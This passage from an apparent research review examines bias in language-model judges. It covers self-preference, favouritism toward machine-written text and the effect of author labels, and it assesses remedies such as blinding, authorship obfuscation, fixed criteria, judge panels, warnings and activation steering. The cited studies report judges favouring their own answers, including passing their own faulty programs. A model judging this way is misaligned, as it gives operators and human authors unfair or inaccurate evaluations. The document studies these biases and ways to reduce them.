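A human label could lead models to choose a passage that broke a rule anyone can check. One passage was supposed to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose that version in 29% of attempts when it was correctly labeled and in 64% when it was labeled as human. People chose it less often when they thought a human had written it, 18% of the time compared with 39%, although these figures come from only about 30 people in each condition.

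The researchers also compared the reasons models gave for their choices and found that the models often changed their standards when the labels were swapped. With correct labels, they praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the Cockney passage of Barbara Wright's Queneau translation as commitment to the accent, but with the labels reversed, one model called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible". Models write these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reveal what caused the choice. Still, the changed standards show that a reasonable-sounding explanation is not evidence that the label had no effect.

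The researchers suggest two sources for this bias. The training text probably contains many complaints about AI writing, and training on human preferences may teach models to defer to people. In either case, the models would have learned a human prejudice and applied it to themselves.

A machine's style can therefore attract a model while the machine's label puts it off. In a second study, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with versions by all 14 models. They chose the machine text 54.5% of the time without labels, but only 39.9% of the time with correct ones. We can separate the two influences by converting these percentages into odds, the chance of choosing the machine text divided by the chance of not choosing it:

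odds with the label = odds without the label × label factor.

The odds were 1.20 without labels and 0.66 with them, so labels multiplied the odds by about 0.55. In the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time. If labels had the same effect there, the odds would fall from 8.1 to 4.5, and the models would still choose the machine text 82% of the time. If the models had chosen it half the time without labels, the same factor would lower the share to 36%.

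The real factor for advertisements could be quite different, since nobody seems to have tested such labels on them. But the example shows that a model can be biased against AI authors and still mostly choose their writing. It also makes results from newer models that can recognize machine text harder to interpret. If such a model infers that an AI wrote a passage and marks it down for that reason, a test without labels will understate its preference for machine style.

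### What the word "AI" tells a model

These experiments don't show a general preference for AI. The models gave more weight to AI participants on science and logic questions, marked down AI authors on literary style, and divided points evenly between other agents and humans. If the models were simply loyal to AI as a group, they should have favored it each time.

The differences make more sense if the label "AI" carries information. It may suggest that a participant knows a lot of science, that a writer is formulaic, or that a recipient has no use for money. People also treat the label as information. *The human-authorship halo* cites research in which people readily trusted algorithms to make objective forecasts but distrusted them on subjective matters.

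Soffer and colleagues also showed that a label can strongly influence models without creating a shared group. They described the other participants as "safety-aligned" or not, and told the model nothing about its own status. The models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members had this credential and 6.2% when they didn't, a gap more than twice the one between AI and human majorities. The models used the credential as a sign of whom to trust, even though it has little to do with whether someone can solve a logic problem.

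The label can also convey how the other party is likely to behave. A model might expect another AI to reason much as it does, and it could be right if the two models are similar. In a game like the stag hunt, the model would then have reason to cooperate more readily with AIs than with people, even if it had no loyalty to AIs.

"AI" isn't a minimal group in Tajfel's sense. "Human" isn't one either, because developers train models specifically to help people and take their wishes seriously. That training could explain why Wang and colleagues' agents didn't shortchange humans and why Soffer and colleagues' models didn't discount a human majority. How developers train models to treat other AIs is much less clear. Soffer and colleagues note that the published guidelines for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cover which agents' instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight it should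 give another agent's answer when the two disagree.

The information a label carries can't fully explain its effect, because models also respond to colors and to the name of a model that doesn't exist. Chen likewise found a modest label effect in most models even when they lost something by giving points away. A model that favors arbitrary groups could well favor AI as a group, in addition to responding to what the label implies about the other party. The existing experiments can't separate these effects, because they change what the model believes about the other party but not the model's own identity.

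To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary both. Soffer and colleagues' models followed AI majorities 17.4% of the time and human majorities 11.8% of the time after the prompt had told them that they were AIs. Suppose the experimenter now told them that they were human. If the two rates stayed the same, the gap would come from what the models believe about AIs and humans in general. If the rates changed places, it would come from membership:

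membership effect = (AI rate − human rate when told it is an AI) − (AI rate − human rate when told it is human).

This comes to zero if the rates stay the same, and to 5.6 − (−5.6), or 11.2 points, if they reverse. Lehr and colleagues ran a very similar test with model names, and the preference did reverse. But a model told it's human may simply imitate how a person would treat machines, so even a reversal would need a check for role-playing. The experimenter could ask some of the models to predict what a human participant would do, without giving them a new identity. If those predictions matched the choices of the models told they were human, imitation would be the simpler explanation.

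## Removing the cue by blinding, rewriting and fixed criteria

An employer who worries that names are influencing her interviewers can ask them to ignore the names, or she can take the names off the applications. Asking works only if the interviewers want to be fair, notice when a name has swayed them, and correct by the right amount. Hiding the names, which is called blinding, requires none of this. But it fails if the rest of the application reveals the same information, and it removes anything useful that the names conveyed.

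### Musicians and job applicants

The best-known evidence for blinding comes from American orchestras, many of which began having musicians audition behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) studied audition records from eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 people and 588 audition rounds. Screens may have encouraged less experienced women to audition, so the researchers compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen. They estimated that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by about 50%, and increased her chance of winning the final round severalfold.

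The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that their estimates were imprecise and that the screen seemed to hurt women in semifinal rounds. In 2019, the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen pointed out that women did worse behind the screen in a plain comparison, which didn't track the same musicians with and without it. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the data were too noisy for strong conclusions. Screens may well have helped women, but the 50% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

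Some orchestras also laid carpet on the stage, because a jury that couldn't see a candidate could still hear her shoes.

Blinding widened the interview gap between minority candidates and others in a French trial. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a program in which the public employment service randomly gave participating firms either ordinary résumés or ones without names, addresses and other personal details. The minority candidates were immigrants, children of immigrants and people from deprived neighborhoods. With ordinary résumés, about 1 in 10 of them got an interview, compared with 1 in 8 other candidates. With anonymous résumés, the figures were about 1 in 22 and 1 in 6.

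The researchers offer two explanations. Participation was voluntary, and the firms that joined were probably already treating minority candidates fairly well. These employers may also have been more forgiving of a gap in someone's work history when the name suggested that the person had faced obstacles, and hiding the name would have removed that benefit. Anonymous résumés might still help at firms that discriminate, but such firms had little reason to join.

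Blinding helps when people would misuse the hidden information, but it can do harm when they would use it to correct for something else. An orchestra jury has little legitimate use for a violinist's sex, whereas the French employers apparently used the name to make such a correction.

### Hiding the author from a model judge

An "AI-written" label is easy to delete, but deleting it doesn't change the text's phrasing, layout or length. In experiments by Laurito and colleagues, the judges saw no labels and still favored machine-written product descriptions.

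Hiding names doesn't stop recent models from favoring their own work either. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated:

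self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

Self-preference averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favored their own answers. If the other judges ranked an answer fourth on average, the model that wrote it would typically rank it between second and third. Revealing the names for 200 of the questions lowered self-preference by 0.094 places, so blinding made these judges very slightly less fair.

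Comparing different judges on the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but a judge may still approve its own wrong answer because the error that produced it also affects its judgment. The comparison also can't detect a preference for machine-written text that all eight models share, because the outside judges are models too.

If the label lowers a text's score, as in *The human-authorship halo*, hiding it can increase the machine's advantage. Suppose a judge adds one point for machine style and takes one off for a machine label. Equally good texts by a person and a machine will get the same score when the label is shown, but the machine's text will win when it's hidden. Something similar happened in France, where the name had been offsetting another disadvantage.

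That isn't a good reason to keep the label, because the two biases would cancel only by luck, and a seller who wants the advantage machine-written text gets can leave the label off. But anyone who blinds a model judge should check whether machine-written texts start winning more often.

### Disguising the style

If a judge favors its own answer because it recognizes the style, changing a few words might reduce the favoritism. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer had a choice and a short explanation. The researchers were most interested in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. They had another model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, then asked the judge again which answer was correct.

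The table shows the results for four of the nine judges. The last column also includes cases where the judge's own answer was correct.

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer, original wording | After two synonyms | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1% |

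Overall accuracy improved for six of the nine judges, with changes ranging from a gain of 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy can fall because a judge that favors its own answers less will also reject some that are right.

The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse. Human raters who compared the two versions of 500 answers found them equally good, and the changes had less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges favored their own answers less because they recognized them less often. But recognition fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points in the four judges above. Swapping a word also tends to make a model's text less predictable to that model, which some programs for detecting machine-written text assume, so fluency could explain the improvement about as well as recognition.

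A more thorough disguise increased self-preference. The researchers had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge's own. A simple fluency account predicts a decrease, since the paraphrase should have made the rival's answer more predictable. Mahbub and Feng think that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, and that no rewording can prevent this without changing what the answer claims.

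Style still mattered. The three strongest of the five main judges became more likely to accept the rival's correct choice when the researchers paired it with an explanation that the judge itself had written.

The judges may also have had less self-preference to remove than it seemed. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge wrongly prefers the replacement just as often, it is bad at the question and not biased toward itself. In a rerun of Mahbub and Feng's setup, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 7B showed much the same pattern, and only Llama 4 Scout favored itself, by 6.5 points. Across four earlier experimental designs,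 this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The synonyms may thus have made some judges more accurate without removing any bias toward themselves.

The method also requires someone to know which answer is the judge's own, because it changes only that answer. A shopping assistant doesn't know who wrote the advertisements it reads, so it would have to rewrite all of them, for example by reducing each one to a list of features, and then compare the lists. This would keep nearly everything a buyer needs to know about a kettle but lose most of what makes one short story better than another.

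### Writing with less of the machine style

Developers could also change how models write. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to base models and to versions of those models further trained as assistants. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Most of the style that Pangram detects therefore seems to come from the later training rather than from machine authorship itself.

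To reduce it, the researchers averaged each model's internal activity while it wrote, and subtracted the base model's average from the assistant's. They treated the difference as a direction within the assistant's activity, and removed whatever lay along that direction as the assistant wrote. Finding the direction took only 25 examples. In 8 of 11 models, Pangram's detection rate then fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, and the text remained relevant and coherent. Removing random directions didn't have this effect. But the method lowered the rate by less than 6 points in two models, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B.

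A shopping assistant can't apply this method to existing advertisements, because it works only while a model is writing and requires access to the model's internal activity. Text that gets past a detector might still appeal to a model judge. But the method would be useful in an experiment where the same model writes product descriptions from the same list of features, with and without the direction. If judges favored only the ordinary versions over human-written descriptions, that would suggest the style from later training causes content favoritism.

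### Deciding on the criteria first

Another approach lets judges see the cue, but only after they have committed to their criteria. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had people evaluate men and women for jobs such as police chief. Some candidates had experience on the streets, while others had more formal education. People tended to decide that the job required whatever credentials the man had, but they didn't rate the men's credentials as stronger than the women's. In another experiment, the discrimination disappeared among people who had to commit to their criteria before they learned a candidate's sex.

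Committing to criteria prevents people from changing the standard to suit a favorite, but they can still misjudge whether the favorite meets it. Model judges can fail in both ways. In *The human-authorship halo*, they changed their standards with the author labels. Pombal and colleagues found that some judges passed their own faulty programs even when the criteria were fixed and software could check whether they were met.

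Fixed criteria may still reduce the problem. On IFEval, the test of simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges graded answers against criteria than when they chose between two answers. However, self-preference was about as low when judges gave each answer an overall score, so the improvement may come mostly from not having to choose between their own answer and another model's, rather than from the criteria.

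*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* reports that using separate criteria helps in direct comparisons. The researchers took pairs of equally good answers and counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in pairs written entirely by other models. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased judge, these rates were 74.1% and 43.4%, a difference of about 31 points. The researchers then asked the four judges with the strongest self-preference to choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the winner.

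Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Much of this came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The average drop for the other three must have been only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The judges reportedly remained about as good at picking the better of two answers, but the answers in this test differed by at least 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, so it could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

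It's also unclear what produced the improvement. The paper describes the original method in one place as a single overall choice and in another as separate scores on the same five dimensions. If the judges were already scoring the five dimensions, the benefit came from making them compare the answers directly, which is hard to reconcile with Pombal and colleagues' results.

Style can easily influence judgments of criteria like clarity and depth. A judge that likes machine phrasing can find the machine's text clearer, deeper and more logical, and those three judgments are enough to decide the winner. This may be why Ansari and colleagues found self-preference both with and without a rubric that covered accuracy, usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness. Criteria protect better against this bias when wording can't satisfy them, such as whether a kettle holds two liters.

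### Why a panel can share a preference

People who distrust a single model judge often use several and take a vote. This should help against self-preference, because if one of five judges wrote an answer, the other four can outvote it. Pombal and colleagues tried a committee of five models from different families on IFEval. It showed less self-preference than its members and was at least as accurate, though some bias remained. Including good judges helped more than including judges from different families.

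Content favoritism is harder to outvote because the other four judges may share it. Suppose three judges score a human-written description that deserves 7 points and a machine-written one that deserves 6.5. All three add a point for machine style, and each also has its own quirk.

| Judge | Human text | Machine text: quality | Shared style bonus | Judge's own quirk | Machine text: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
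| A | 7.0 | 6.5 | +1.0 | +0.6 | 8.1 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.5 | +1.0 | −0.2 | 7.3 |
| C | 7.0 | 6.5 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 7.1 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

The quirks cancel, but the bonus survives in full. The worse description wins by half a point, and the vote is unanimous. In general,

error of the average = shared bonus + average of the quirks.

Adding judges tends to shrink the second term and does nothing to the first.

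Majority voting can magnify a preference that judges share. If three judges each choose the machine text 70% of the time when both texts are equally good, and their choices are otherwise independent, the majority will choose it 78% of the time. With nine such judges, the figure is 90%.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports both individual and shared biases in models that judge summaries. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model tended to choose the last summary it read, while a small Mistral model favored the first. Combining the two in a panel could partly cancel these order biases. But both models also tended to choose machine-written summaries over human ones, in similar patterns, and a panel would keep that bias. Not every panel would have it, since Liu and colleagues found that five newer models mostly chose human summaries.

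Judges share many other errors as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced less than one such case. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

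effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. However many judges with that correlation someone adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

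Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Strong models shared far fewer errors with weaker open models than with each other, so mixing the two kinds produced more independent votes. The effect of mixing on accuracy differed between RewardBench, which tests judges on general answers, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which tests them on answers that raise safety concerns.

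| Panel | Judges | Effective votes on RewardBench | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Small open models | 5 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Six strong models and five small ones | 11 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing families didn't make errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. As the example of the nine judges shows, independence alone wouldn't be enough, because independent errors can still mostly be in the same direction.

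A panel of AI judges has to be checked against a standard from outside the panel. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared panels with human raters and found that going from one judge to five brought the scores closer to the human ones. But where the models departed from human judgment in the same way, averaging more of them only gave a more precise estimate of that shared departure. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share. For content favoritism, these could be pairs of human and machine texts that people consider equally good. If a panel scores the machine texts a point higher on average, an operator can subtract that point from later scores of machine texts, at least for the same kind of text and the same judges.

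## Correcting the judge with warnings, shared identity and norms

An operator can subtract a point from every machine-written text only if she knows which texts those are. If she doesn't, she can leave the texts unchanged and try to get the judge to correct its own verdicts. People often have to correct their own judgments too, as when a manager has met an applicant and can't forget what he looks like.

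Wilson and Brekke (1994) described what such a correction requires. Suppose a teacher has marked an essay by a pupil she dislikes. To put the mark right, she has to:

- notice that the dislike may have affected it
- want to correct it
- know in which direction the dislike moved the mark, and by how much
- have enough control over her judgment to make that adjustment

The third condition is hard to meet, because she never sees the mark she would have given without the dislike. Whatever adjustment she makes,

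remaining bias = original bias − correction.

If a teacher's dislike lowered a pupil's mark by 5 points and she adds 3, he is still 2 points short. If she adds 8, he gets 3 too many. A correction reduces the bias only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original bias. So a warning strong enough to correct a very biased judge could make a slightly biased one more biased.

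People sometimes correct too much. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) asked people for their impression of someone after a task had brought favorable or unfavorable words to mind. The impressions normally shifted toward those words, but they shifted the other way when the researchers reminded people of the task. Meyers-Levy (1997) attributes this kind of reversal to people overcorrecting for an influence they consider inappropriate. But people can also correct too little. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), wrote that making people aware of a bias had eliminated it in some studies and led to insufficient adjustment in others.

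### Warning people about repetition

Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told people about the illusory truth effect and asked them to avoid it. In the first experiment, they advised people to consider whether they had already seen a statement during the session, but this didn't significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that people had understood the warning, and the effect became smaller but didn't disappear. They found no sign of overcorrection.

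In three experiments, *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) found that the illusory truth effect was more than twice as large when people had no warning before they first read the statements. The difference lasted for at least three to six days. Warning people only later, when they judged the statements, made no detectable difference. Many experiments on illusory truth include an early warning in their ordinary instructions, so the pooled estimate from Ye and colleagues probably understates the effect of repetition in daily life, where warnings are rare.

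In a related bias, people tend to treat something as important or common because it comes to mind easily. *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice* (Fitzsimons, 2002) describes research by Menon and Raghubir in which people relied less on ease of recall if the researchers discredited it beforehand. Discrediting it after people had experienced it didn't stop it from affecting their judgments.

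An early warning may work because it makes people check statements as they read them. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) had people rate the truth of each statement when they first saw it. Across four experiments, this removed the later effect of repetition, but only when people knew enough to recognize the false statements. It didn't help with obscure claims, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president (The Psychologist). In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) found that the method also reduced the effect for news headlines in a test with 575 people.

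Wanting to be accurate isn't enough to prevent illusory truth, the tendency to find repeated statements more believable. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) reports an experiment in which a possible $1 bonus had no effect on it, even when researchers repeatedly reminded people of the money. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite work in which the effect persisted despite both payment and advice from reliable sources. These people had a motive to correct themselves, but probably didn't know which judgments repetition had affected.

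A warning's position could matter for a language model too. In a standard transformer, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a warning can change how the model processes the texts only if it comes before them, though a later warning can still change how the model uses what it has processed. Nobody appears to have tested whether moving the warning changes content favoritism.

An early truth rating also prevented the illusory truth effect in the model that Griffin and colleagues tested. But if the method depends on knowledge, as it does in people, it will do little for a shopping assistant that cannot check two advertisements' claims about a kettle.

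### Telling a hiring model to ignore the author

Xu and colleagues tested an instruction against a bias much closer to content favoritism. They started with 2,245 résumés from a website for job seekers, all written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of the document. For each résumé, the model then saw only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and had to choose the stronger by answering "A" or "B".

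The researchers measured bias as a gap:

gap = share of choices for the model's own summary − share for the human summary.

A gap of 82 points therefore means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, with gaps of 26 to 98 points. After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, six models still had gaps of 67 to 82 points. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had no gap. In an earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, Xu and colleagues gave a range of 68% to 92%, so the estimates depend somewhat on the analysis.

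The researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to see how this could affect applicants. A judge chose four résumés from a pool of ten, with a human and a machine version for each of five candidates. An unbiased judge would choose two of each kind on average, but the machine versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. At 60%, machine versions take about 2.5 of the four places.

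Part of the gap may exist because the models wrote better summaries. They worked from the whole résumé, and GPT-4o's sample summary includes a degree, two languages and several previous jobs. A human summary might leave all of that out, and the judge couldn't look it up. In a further test, the researchers told the models to polish the human summaries without adding or removing information. When the adjusted estimates are converted in the same way, GPT-4o's gap falls from 82 points to about 49, while GPT-4 Turbo's falls only from 67 to about 63. Extra information could therefore explain a good deal of GPT-4o's preference but little of GPT-4 Turbo's. Human raters also sometimes preferred a human summary that the models rejected, although only three people rated each comparison.

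The paper calls the bias self-preference, but none of the models chose between a human summary and one by a different model. When the models compared machine summaries, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference either way. Much of the gap is probably content favoritism, which would have helped a summary by almost any capable model.

The researchers tried two remedies on three of the judges. One was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and to "focus only on the quality of the content." The other was a majority vote between the judge and two small Llama models that had shown little or no bias. These are the adjusted gaps in points:

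| Judge | No remedy | Told to ignore the author | Vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

With the instruction, Llama still chose its own summary about 65% of the time, and the other two judges chose theirs about 80% of the time. The judges corrected too little, as we would expect from Wilson and Brekke's conditions. The instruction specified what to ignore but not which side the judges favored or by how much. They also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reach a first verdict and then revise it.

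Xu and colleagues think the instruction worked by making it harder for the judges to recognize their own text. They didn't measure recognition, though, and a reminder to focus on content could have reduced the influence of style whether or not the judges recognized their own text. Giving some judges only the first half of the instruction and others only the second would help separate these explanations.

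Much of the larger improvement from voting could have come from random votes rather than fairer judges. If the two small models had flipped coins, they would have disagreed half the time, leaving the decision to the large model. The rest of the time they would have decided the vote together, favoring the human summary as often as the machine one. That alone would have cut GPT-4o's gap in half, from 82 points to 41, compared with the actual drops of 60% to 71% across the large models. Llama 3.2 1B's choices had almost no connection to the text features the researchers measured. The paper doesn't report whether the panel remained as good at finding the better summary, which an employer would want to know.

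### Changing the model's internal activity

If a model doesn't follow a warning, an operator with access to its internal activity can try to change that activity directly. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on four kinds of bias. They tested prompts meant to reduce bias on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and changed internal activity in the Llama and Qwen models.

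To find out what to change, they gave each model pairs of prompts with the same structure, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. For example, both prompts in one pair mentioned that some events are easier to recall than others, but only one warned that ease of recall doesn't reliably show how common an event is. The researchers averaged the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered, much as Anand and colleagues did with writing style. This technique is called activation steering.

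The first attempt compared prompts that contained a debiasing instruction with prompts that didn't. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the resulting activity more than 99% of the time, but it was mostly detecting the instruction itself. Matching the structure of the prompts reduced this problem.

| Bias | Effect of a debiasing prompt | Reduction in bias from steering | Change in Qwen's scores on other tasks |
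|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates and decisions, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number | Accuracy 4.4% lower | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Comparisons that depend on the order of the options | Accuracy 1.1% lower | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
| Stereotypes about social groups | Accuracy 5.9% higher | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Picking the first answer to an opinion question | Independence from position 40.5% higher | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

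The prompts greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first answer to an opinion question, but they didn't help with order bias when a model compared two options, which is closer to what a model judge does. An instruction that works well on one bias can evidently fail on another that looks similar, and can even make judgment slightly worse.

Steering reduced all four biases by similar amounts. Llama's average score on 25 other tests fell by less than a point. Qwen's scores fell a lot when the researchers steered it against the first two biases, which required stronger steering.

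However, random changes to the models' activity worked nearly as well. The directions the researchers had learned from the prompts reduced bias by only 1.6% more, and a direction learned for one bias worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that many changes can reduce bias. It could also mean that disturbing a model makes its answers less consistent, so they no longer lean one way. In that case, as with adding coin flips to a panel, a lower bias score wouldn't show that the model had become a better judge.

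None of the four biases involves a choice between human and machine text, so the results are indirect evidence about content favoritism. An experiment on content favoritism would need to check whether a steered judge stops favoring the machine text when the two texts are equally good, and whether it still prefers the better text when one is clearly better.

### Giving the judge a different group

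Warnings are meant to help people resist the effect of a group boundary. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989) tried to change the boundary itself. They brought together two groups of three people and used seating and group names to make them think of themselves as one group of six, as two groups, or as six individuals. People showed less bias when they thought of themselves as one group or as individuals than when they still saw two groups.

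The two successful methods worked differently. People merged into a single group came to like the former outsiders more, while people who saw everyone as an individual mostly came to like their former group mates less. Psychologists call the first method recategorization. It doesn't require people to notice their bias or work out how far to adjust for it, because former outsiders now get the benefit of being insiders.

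For a language model, recategorization could be a sentence in the prompt that puts the model and the people it deals with on the same team. This might well have an effect, since Lehr and colleagues reversed GPT-4o's preference between model names by telling it that it was a rival model. But nobody appears to have tested whether a shared team changes how a model treats humans compared with other AIs. The prompt could also create a new out-group. A negotiating agent told that it is on its client's team may treat the other side even less fairly.

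The closest test gave a model a different group identity instead of merging two groups into one. In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o rated its agreement with six Democratic and six Republican statements from −3 to 3, answering each one 100 times. With no identity in the prompt, it averaged 2.43 for the Democratic statements and −1.53 for the Republican ones. When it was told that it was a Republican who wanted fewer government services, the averages changed to −0.54 and 0.90.

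They ran a similar test with statements that were hostile to men or to women. GPT-4o rejected both, but rejected hostility to women more strongly, so they told it to suppose it was a man. The table compares the new identities with a plain instruction not to discriminate. A positive number means the model still favored the side it originally favored.

| Instruction | Political gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
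| None | 3.96 | 1.52 |
| Do not discriminate | 3.00 | 0.43 |
| Identity from the disfavored group | −1.44 | 0.28 |

The paper reports that the political gap fell from 3.96 to 1.44. This is correct for the gap's size, but its direction reversed, so the model now favored Republican statements. In terms of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, the new identity overcorrected by more than a third, shifting the gap by 5.40 points when 3.96 would have removed it. A vaguer instruction, to be mindful of not being biased, corrected too little and left a gap of 3.78.

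The right gap also may not be zero. The two sets of statements concern different subjects, including corporate regulation and whether people can feel naturally homosexual, so a fair judge needn't agree with both sets equally. Dong and colleagues don't say what gap would be appropriate, and without that we can't know how large the original bias was or how much correction it needs.

The gender gap shrank by 1.24 points. Of this, 0.74 came from the model rejecting hostility to men more strongly, and 0.50 came from it rejecting hostility to women less strongly, which is hard to call an improvement. As in the experiment by Gaertner and colleagues, a gap can close either because one side is treated better or because the other is treated worse, so anyone who tries this remedy should report both changes.

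Giving the judge a new identity is unlikely to be a good remedy for content favoritism. Telling the judge that it is human might make it imitate people's complaints about AI writing and penalize any text that sounds machine-written. If the judge favors a style without inferring who wrote the text, changing its group might have no effect.

### Why contact needs a memory

People can also become less prejudiced by spending time with members of another group. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies and found an average correlation of −0.21 between contact and prejudice, equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. Many of these studies were surveys, though, and people who are less prejudiced to begin with may seek out more contact.

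Paluck and colleagues (2019) looked only at experiments that randomly assigned people to have contact and measured the results at least a day later. Across the 27 they found, contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none tested whether contact reduced those prejudices in people over 25. Contact probably helps, but the evidence is thinnest for some of the cases people care about most.

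The effects of shorter interventions can fade quickly. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine ways of reducing implicit racial bias, the automatic associations that researchers infer from how fast people sort words and faces. One was a vivid story in which a Black character rescues the participant from a white attacker. In experiments with 6,321 people, all nine methods reduced the bias immediately, but none had a measurable effect several hours to several days later.

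Contact has no clear counterpart in most language models. It changes people because they carry what they gain from one meeting, such as new knowledge or less anxiety, into the next. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while people use it. The model might deal fairly with a human seller for a hundred turns, but once that conversation ends, nothing from it affects how the model treats the next seller.

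Some assistants store notes and insert them into later prompts. The notes give the model a record of contact, but they work like any other text in the prompt. If an operator deletes them, their effect is gone, and if she writes notes about meetings that never happened, the model has no experience of its own to check them against. Developers can also train a later model on records of conversations. That could produce a lasting change, but it resembles education more than contact, because the developers choose which conversations to include and what the model should learn from them.

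Instructions, steering and retraining differ in how long their effects last. An instruction affects only the context that contains it. Steering lasts as long as an operator keeps applying it. Retraining changes the weights, so it can affect every later conversation. Panickssery and colleagues found that even a fairly small amount of retraining can change a model's self-preference.

An instruction's short-lived effect is less of a problem for a model than for a person. An employer can't easily repeat an exercise before every decision an interviewer makes, but software can put the same warning in every prompt. Because the software adds the warning each time, an operator who discovers that it causes overcorrection can weaken it the same day.

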